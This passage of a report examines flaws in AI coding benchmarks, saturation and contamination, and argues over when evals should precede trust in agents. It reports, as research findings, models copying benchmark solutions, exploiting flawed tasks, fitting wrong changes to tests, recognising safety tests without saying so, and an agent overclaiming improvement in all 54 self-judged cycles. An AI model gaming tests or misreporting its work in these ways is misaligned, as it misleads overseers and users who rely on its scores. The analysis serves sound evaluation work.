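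These tests show that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't measure how many points that added to their scores. Memory especially helps on flawed tasks, since a model that remembers the original fix may also remember the function name that the task's own tests require. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

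### Four kinds of flaw in SWE-Bench Pro

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of this benchmark as well. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. One review, by Codex-based agents with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. The other, by five human engineers per task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July, less than five months after making it.

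The flaws fall into four groups:

| Flaw | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a function name that the task never mentions | Lowers them, because correct work fails |
| Underspecified description | The tests check three fixes but the task describes one | Lowers them, because the agent can't know what to do |
| Low-coverage tests | Users should be able to register without an email address, but every test supplies one | Raises them, because incomplete work passes |
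| Misleading description | The tests expect an "is not one of" comparison to return the wrong answer | Usually lowers them, because an agent that follows the description fails |

The last two examples come from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a review of 100 random tasks published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The review, which used Claude for the analysis, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. OpenAI's agent review found low-coverage tests in only 4.1% of the benchmark, and its human review found them in 9.4%. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's filter relied in part on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests tend to produce passes.

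Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders had a false-pass rate of 8% and a false-rejection rate of 25%. If both rates are shares of all the attempts it reviewed, the errors lowered the overall score by about 17 points.

High scores on a benchmark like this can be a warning sign. Apart from low-coverage tests, OpenAI's agent review found flaws that should block correct work in about 23% of the tasks. If those tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 77%. The best score was 80.3%, so the top agent must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests checked for or by finding the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

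### Saturation, and the same agents on a harder test

A benchmark is saturated when the leading agents pass so many tasks that it can no longer tell them apart. When *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0 of its command-line benchmark, the best agents scored under 65%. By version 2.1 they were bunched around 80%, so the maintainers built version 3.0 from 74 harder tasks. Terminal-Bench published these results for six models:

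| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The ranking mostly carried over, but the percentages didn't. Fable 5 stayed first and the bottom two stayed last, although Grok 4.5 fell from second to fourth. This is an easy test of whether results carry over, because the same team built both versions.

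Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed in August 2026. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that the latest models solved every time and two whose solutions had become public. They also gave agents up to eight hours per task, so that few would run out of time. They now change the first digit of the version number when old results are no longer valid and everyone must rerun their agents. By November, a blog post that peralice links to already called version 4 saturated.

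### How far a team's work is from the benchmark

Even a faultless benchmark covers only certain kinds of work. SWE-bench Verified is entirely in Python, and Brand and Denain found that nearly half of its tasks come from Django. Most are small repairs, and the benchmark's reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of the tasks in less than an hour. Half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. A team that builds new features in a private Go codebase is therefore doing quite different work, in code that no model was trained on.

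Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on code licensed from private companies. One task is to make a billing service charge every customer the right tax, which involves two versions of an outside tax service and a separate ledger. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 38.8% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had narrowly led Terminal-Bench 3.0 ahead of Fable 5, came last of eight with 16.2%, though several of the agents that beat it were newer. The ranking is also very uncertain, because each agent tried only ten tasks, eight times each. The margin of error on the top score is between 11 and 30 points, depending on how consistent the agent is on each task.

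The harness adds to the mismatch. Brand and Denain measured 33% for one DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. Some benchmark sites run every model in the same setup, as in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, while others use the harness supplied by the company that makes each model. The first method is better for comparing models, and the second is closer to what a software developer will use. Raghavendra and colleagues tried both on SWE Atlas. GPT-5.4 scored 43% in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42% in Claude Code. In a shared minimal harness, Opus scored 39% and GPT-5.4 scored 38%, but both differences are too small to mean much.

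### Coding benchmarks in late 2026

Newer benchmarks mostly try to fix one or two of these problems:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 repaired tasks from SWE-Bench Pro | Checked instructions, and grading in a clean environment |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work, some of it outside coding | Regular repairs and replacements |
| DeepSWE | 113 new tasks in 91 projects and five languages | No published solution to remember or look up |
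| SWE Atlas | 284 tasks in answering questions about code, writing tests and restructuring code | Written quality criteria as well as tests |
| ProgramBench | 200 programs to rebuild | Tests of behaviour only, so any internal design can pass |
| Real-SWE | Ten tasks from private companies | Code that isn't on the public internet |

Reference solutions in DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark, average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model. A wide spread helps rank agents, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right. Benchmark tasks also stop being new once someone publishes the solutions.

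In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, the agent receives a program it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. This avoids tests that require a particular function name. However, the originals are open-source programs such as SQLite, so a model may have seen their code in training. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers a separate set of 50 tasks with extra checks for fairness and cheating.

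The written criteria in SWE Atlas lower scores considerably. On its restructuring tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model would score 60% to 80% on the tests alone, but none scored above 39% in the shared harness when the criteria were included. The agents often left old code behind or did only part of the restructuring, which tests of behaviour can't detect. The researchers also compared the agents' answers with the reference solutions and found no clear sign of memorisation.

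### When a model recognises a test

A model can also recognise that it is being tested even if it has not seen the task before. Most of the evidence comes from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves acceptably, for instance by giving it a chance to sabotage its work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs such tests before models are released. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. In earlier work, the institute found that every model it tested could reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real use when prompted to do so.

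Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to nearly matching US models within a few months. Counting how often a model mentions a test may underestimate how often it recognises one. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said that the model did not always say when it was aware of being tested.

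A model's ability to recognise tests does not by itself show that its coding scores are inflated. A model can pass an alignment test by behaving well when it recognises the test, but recognising a coding test doesn't help it fix the bug. It gains an unfair advantage if it has memorised the solution (contamination) or exploits a weakness in the grader.

An agent that recognizes a benchmark could still look more trustworthy than it is. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts when told that it was in a benchmark. The effect is not consistent, though. When peralice raised the target score on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known flaws and gave it to Fable 5.2, the model exploited the flaws.

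### Using public scores to make a shortlist

A benchmark with flawed tasks can still be useful for comparing agents. A task that no agent can pass lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Contamination is more damaging, because one model may have seen more of the answers than another. A large lead is therefore more convincing if it also appears on a benchmark with newly written or private tasks.

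When Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%, Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% and GLM 5.2 scored 5.1%. A team choosing an agent for difficult command-line work could reasonably have dropped GLM 5.2 and tried the other two on its own tasks. The top two scores were too close to justify preferring either agent, but Sol's runs cost about 40% less, which was a good reason to try it first.

Public scores are also useful for judging roughly what agents can do. Brand and Denain argue that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects without help. Such scores still wouldn't show that an agent could handle 20 requests in a row, or that maintainers would accept its fixes, since maintainers in METR's study rejected many passing changes. A team that needs to know those things has to test for them in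 its own eval.

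## Should evals come before confidence in an agent?

Evals don't always have to come before confidence in an agent. A team can build a useful agent before it has any evals, and it can accept a small, reversible change because a good check passed. The case for evals is strongest when a team wants to remove a check or an approval step, because then it can rely only on the agent's record.

"Evals first" can mean writing evals before building an agent, getting eval results before relying on it, or getting them before giving it more freedom. The first applies mainly to companies that make agents, while the other two apply to anyone who uses one.

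### Before building the agent

Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about an edge case, and they have to settle the disagreement to write the test. Anthropic also builds some features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. If the evals already exist when a new model arrives, the team can quickly find out which bets were right. A team that writes its evals later may have to work out the success criteria from a live system.

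In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025), who teach a course on evals, answer "Generally no". They argue that language models can fail in too many ways to predict, and that evals written in advance tend to test imagined errors. They recommend studying the system's actual errors first, then writing evals for those that matter enough to justify the effort. They make an exception for known constraints, such as "never mention competitors". For a coding agent, "never push directly to the main branch" would qualify.

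Claude Code's history is closer to this advice. According to Anthropic, the team began by making quick changes based on feedback from staff and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow areas such as concision and file edits, then for more complex behaviors such as over-engineering. Bolt, whose agent builds applications, started building evals after its product was already widely used.

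Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, took a similar route. In a conference talk, *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway*, Cline's Ara Khan (2026) recalls that the team dismissed the available evals and relied on "vibes", and says OpenAI's Codex team did the same. Cline later paid users who had agreed to share their coding sessions, and put a lot of manual effort into turning their work into tasks. It could not have collected those examples before it had users.

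The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic's guide advises drawing the first tasks from real failures, so someone must already have used the agent. People also use "eval-driven development" to mean different things. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) describes it as continuous evaluation during development and after release, whereas Husain and Shankar object only to writing evals before the feature exists.

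Some advocates also define "eval" very broadly. In *Evals are the new PRD*, Aakash told Ankur Goyal, who runs the eval-software company Braintrust, that some product leaders had built very valuable features "just on vibes". Goyal replied that vibe checks are a form of eval. A summary of Latent Space's *The Great Evals Debate* (2025), a podcast with Goyal and the engineer Malte Ubl, likewise puts vibes and rigorous tests on one scale. By that definition, almost every team has evals from the start, so the advice to write them first adds nothing. A developer can learn a lot from trying an agent informally, but the resulting impression isn't a test they can rerun on next month's model to compare results.

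Some experimental evidence supports watching an agent work before writing its evals. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined how well coding agents write evals for other agents, using a benchmark of 20 agents. Evals based on records of actual runs scored 73% to 77% higher for quality than those based on static analysis, which examines code without running it. The comparison did not measure whether anyone used the evals to improve an agent.

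### Before relying on it

Anthropic acknowledges that manual testing and intuition can take a new agent surprisingly far. But when users report that the agent has become worse, the team needs evals to compare the versions and tell whether they are right. According to Anthropic, evals also cut the time needed to assess a new model from weeks to days. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that the video-editing company Descript replays real user projects and gets results on quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change.

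Evals can also correct a team's habits. Cline worked better with Anthropic's models than with Gemini. Khan says working to raise Cline's eval scores helped the team improve support for other models. Developers who all preferred Claude might not have noticed the problem.

The main objection is that an eval can measure the wrong thing, or measure the right things without showing how much each one matters. Anthropic ran into the second problem in March 2026, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In internal evals, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. The evals had measured the drawback, but users cared about it more than Anthropic expected. The company reversed the change after about five weeks and called it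 "the wrong tradeoff".

In *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale*, a session by Replit and Anthropic, Catasta and Moran (2026) make the broader claim that most teams can't build evals that predict performance in production. Replit was presenting its own benchmark as a remedy, and the session's description gives no figures to support the claim.

Evals also take time. Willison (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, quotes Husain as saying that error analysis and evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time on his projects. That includes studying failures as well as writing tests, and a first suite of 20 to 50 tasks takes far less time. Still, a small team that uses an off-the-shelf agent for minor edits could easily spend more time on an eval than it would lose to the agent's mistakes.

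Many organisations rely on agents without much automated evaluation. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Gonzalez, Stoica and colleagues surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and conducted 20 case studies. They found that 74% of production agents depended mainly on human evaluation and that 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These figures describe agents that had reached production, in many fields besides coding. They show that close supervision is a common alternative to automated evals, but not that it works as well.

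### Before giving it more freedom

An agent that no longer needs approval for each action can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Jarmak therefore recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, based on a separate track record for each. Hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely replace a system's passwords and keys.

The record should include what people changed before approving the agent's proposals. Suppose a reviewer approves every database query but first has to correct the agent's choice of database. The approval rate is 100%, yet an unsupervised agent would make the same serious error every time. The number of proposals matters too. Nine unmodified approvals out of 10 and 90 out of 100 both give a rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 60% in the first case and 83% in the second.

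Jarmak found a practitioner's article that proposed removing human approval once about 95% of approvals were unmodified, but the article reported no measurements to support that threshold. A better threshold would depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Jarmak would permanently keep human approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences, since a team may never see enough trials to rule out a rare disaster. For example, a company that replaces its payment system once in ten years will not get the 300 or so flawless trials needed to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

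Human approval needs testing as well. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions for a person, then found in an audit that some scripts bypassed it when a component was missing. A team can test for this by rejecting a harmless action, then disabling part of the approval system and trying again. The action should stay blocked both times.

### Can a strong check replace the record?

Osmani would always prefer "a much better feedback loop to a slightly better model". A bolder version of this view is that, with a strong enough check, the agent's record doesn't matter at all. As in the earlier calculation, the agent's success rate sets the starting odds that a change is correct, and a pass multiplies them. How much the record still matters depends on the size of that multiplier. The table gives the chance that an accepted change is wrong for two invented agents, assuming that each check passes 95%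 of correct changes:

| Wrong changes that pass the check | Agent right 95% of the time | Agent right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5% | 50% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 24% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

With the weak check in the second row, choosing the better agent means 22 fewer wrong changes per 100 accepted. With the strongest check, it means about one fewer per 1,000. An agent's record then hardly matters if a mistake is cheap, but it may still matter if a mistake costs millions, because the odds of correctness are still 19 times as high for the better agent. Only a check with no false passes would make the two agents' accepted work equally reliable, and even then the weaker agent would need about twice as many attempts per accepted change.

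A team also has to show that the check is this strong. To show that it passes fewer than 1% of wrong changes, the team would likewise need to see it catch about 300 of them in a row. An agent that is right 90% of the time would need about 3,000 attempts to produce 300 wrong changes, and the team would have to sort those attempts into right and wrong, which is most of what an eval does. Planting faults takes less work, but they may be easier to catch than the agent's own mistakes.

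The false-pass rate also depends on the agent. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time, and a check catches 95% of ordinary mistakes. The second agent fits half of its wrong changes to the tests, and those all pass. About 1.3% of the first agent's accepted changes are wrong, compared with 12% of the second's. A team choosing between them needs an eval to learn how often each agent fits wrong changes to the tests, because the check can't show this.

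At the other extreme, a check that accepts everything leaves the odds unchanged. Jarmak describes an experiment in which Park and Choi (2026) gave the same agent different sources of feedback. When the agent's own verdict decided whether to keep each change, it claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% of the changes had made no difference or made things worse. Accepting them all lost 19% of the best result reached. The problem disappeared on a task where the judge could verify success from the finished work. The experiment is good evidence for independent checks, at least in the setting it studied, but it did not test whether a team should run evals first.

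### A help page and a payment migration

Suppose one agent moves the contact box on a help page, and another moves a company's customers to a new payment system. In both cases the tests pass, but they would also have passed 30% of wrong changes. (The examples and costs are invented.)

Suppose an agent's change has passed an imperfect check. If the change is a page edit that takes ten minutes to undo, the expected cost of accepting it is 2.4 minutes, even if the agent is right only half the time. If it is a payment migration that would cost £500,000 if faulty, the expected cost is about £8,000, even if the agent is right 95% of the time. A stricter check that passed only 1% of wrong changes would reduce the migration's expected cost to about £280, so it would be worth several days' work.

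| Evidence or precaution | Help page | Payment migration |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's record | None needed | Eval results on billing tasks, or the assumption that the agent is unreliable |
| Before merging | A browser check that the box appears and its link works, and a quick look on a phone | A full human review, a comparison of both systems on past payments, and a trial migration on a copy of the data |
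| First release | All visitors | A small group of customers for a full billing cycle |
| Monitoring | Page errors and complaints | Daily comparison with the payment provider's records |
| If it goes wrong | Restore the old page | Stop new charges, switch systems back and correct customers' payments |

In the trial migration, the team should compare the total amounts before and after, then run the migration again to confirm that no payment is copied twice. It should also interrupt a run halfway through and resume it, because a migration that works without interruption may still lose records when it resumes.

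A good eval score might justify letting the agent write the migration, and a poor score would be a reason to have an engineer do it. But even a good score can't show that this migration handles this company's old refunds correctly, so it isn't a reason to skip any of the payment checks.

The agent's account should also be unable to delete both the payment records and their backups. Jarmak ranks this kind of separation first by the harm it could prevent, although the supporting evidence is two incident reports. A team doesn't need an eval to justify the separation. It can test it by trying to delete a test backup from the agent's account and confirming that the system blocks the deletion.

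The help page belongs in the left-hand column only if a mistake on it would do little harm. If the agent also changed a price or a legal notice on the page, restoring the old version would not undo promises already made to customers.

### Release in stages, with a way back

The payment team can start by having the new system calculate each charge without moving any money, while the old system continues to collect payments. The team investigates every difference between the two systems' charges, then moves a small group of customers to the new system.

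That group has to generate enough payments to reveal a rare fault. If the new system double-charges one payment in 1,000, a trial of 200 payments has an 82% chance of missing the fault, while a trial of 3,000 has a 5% chance. The larger trial would double-charge about three payments, compared with 300 in a full release covering 300,000. Even a large trial will miss a fault if it leaves out the conditions that trigger it, such as an error in annual renewals when the trial runs in a month that has none.

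Rollback also takes preparation. Restoring the old code doesn't return money to customers, and the old system won't have records of payments made through the new one. The team needs to copy new payments back to the old system throughout the trial and practise switching back before it moves the first customer.

Monitoring can reveal faults that evals miss, but the evidence is often hard to interpret. When the idle-session bug described earlier reached Claude Code users in spring 2026, they were already complaining about quality because of the change in reasoning effort. Anthropic said that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that the problems affected different users at different times. An unrelated display change also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, which made it harder to reproduce.

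Anthropic now plans to use gradual rollouts and soak periods (running a change for a while before wider release) for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. A gradual rollout gives the team a comparison group, so if complaints rise only among users with the new version, the change is probably the cause. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers receive.

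Willison reports that Claude Code features go to Anthropic's employees first, and that the team releases only those that employees keep using. Continued use is a sensible test of whether a feature is worth having, but it is weak evidence that the feature works correctly, since employees may not notice its faults.

The payment team can check the provider's records to see what customers paid, but most agent work has no such record. Anthropic's guide notes that production data often lacks a known right answer, and that user feedback is sparse and skewed towards severe problems. If nobody complains about the help page, the new layout may be fine, or visitors may have left because they couldn't find the contact box.

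### Do teams with evals do better?

Many experienced people say evals should come first. In the letter *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 1*, Andrew Ng calls a disciplined process for evals and error analysis the "single biggest predictor" of how quickly a team improves its agent. Willison considers robust evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and guesswork. Replit says its evaluation process turned weeks of engineering into overnight gains.

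None of these accounts includes a comparison group. Teams with good evals may also have more experienced engineers, more users and more money, any of which could explain their progress. Conference speakers mostly come from projects that worked, and several advocates sell eval software or courses. The causes are hard to separate even within one company. Khan reports that Cline first scored about 43% on Terminal-Bench, then changed the memory, processing power, time limits and reasoning settings, but gives neither a final score nor the effect of each change.

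Research on ordinary practice is also less encouraging than the success stories. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that evaluation of language-model products in production is "both essential and broken". Its own research covers what startups and self-employed developers without dedicated evaluation staff managed to do, as well as their failed attempts and workarounds.

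Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is the most useful guide to the evidence because it grades the support for each practice. The review draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records. Evidence is "strong" when a controlled comparison or similarly specific measurement tests the claim itself, and "directional" when it supports only a mechanism or the likely direction of an effect. Case reports are "corroborating", and a fourth category covers null or conflicting results.

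The practice closest to "evals before reliance" is replaying a fixed set of the team's own tasks before each release. The strong evidence for it comes from a benchmark of agents that use tools over several turns, and that evidence supports only repeated trials with automatic checks. Jarmak found no measurement of what a team gains by choosing its own tasks or replaying them before every release. The argument for doing so is reasonable, but no study in the reviewed literature compared teams that did it with teams that didn't. A company with many teams could make that comparison by introducing evals to each team at a randomly chosen time and counting reverted changes and incidents.

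A team needn't wait for such a study before adopting a sensible precaution. Jarmak ranked 52 practices by urgency, and urgency had almost no correlation with having strong evidence (−0.004). Jarmak alone judged both the urgency and the evidence, and no outside reviewers had yet checked the evidence grades.

When time is short, Jarmak would keep four controls: an automatic acceptance check, separate permissions for ordinary work and recovery, a record of the exact version tested and accepted, and a comparison with the cheapest credible alternative on the same tasks, which is the only one of the four that requires an eval.
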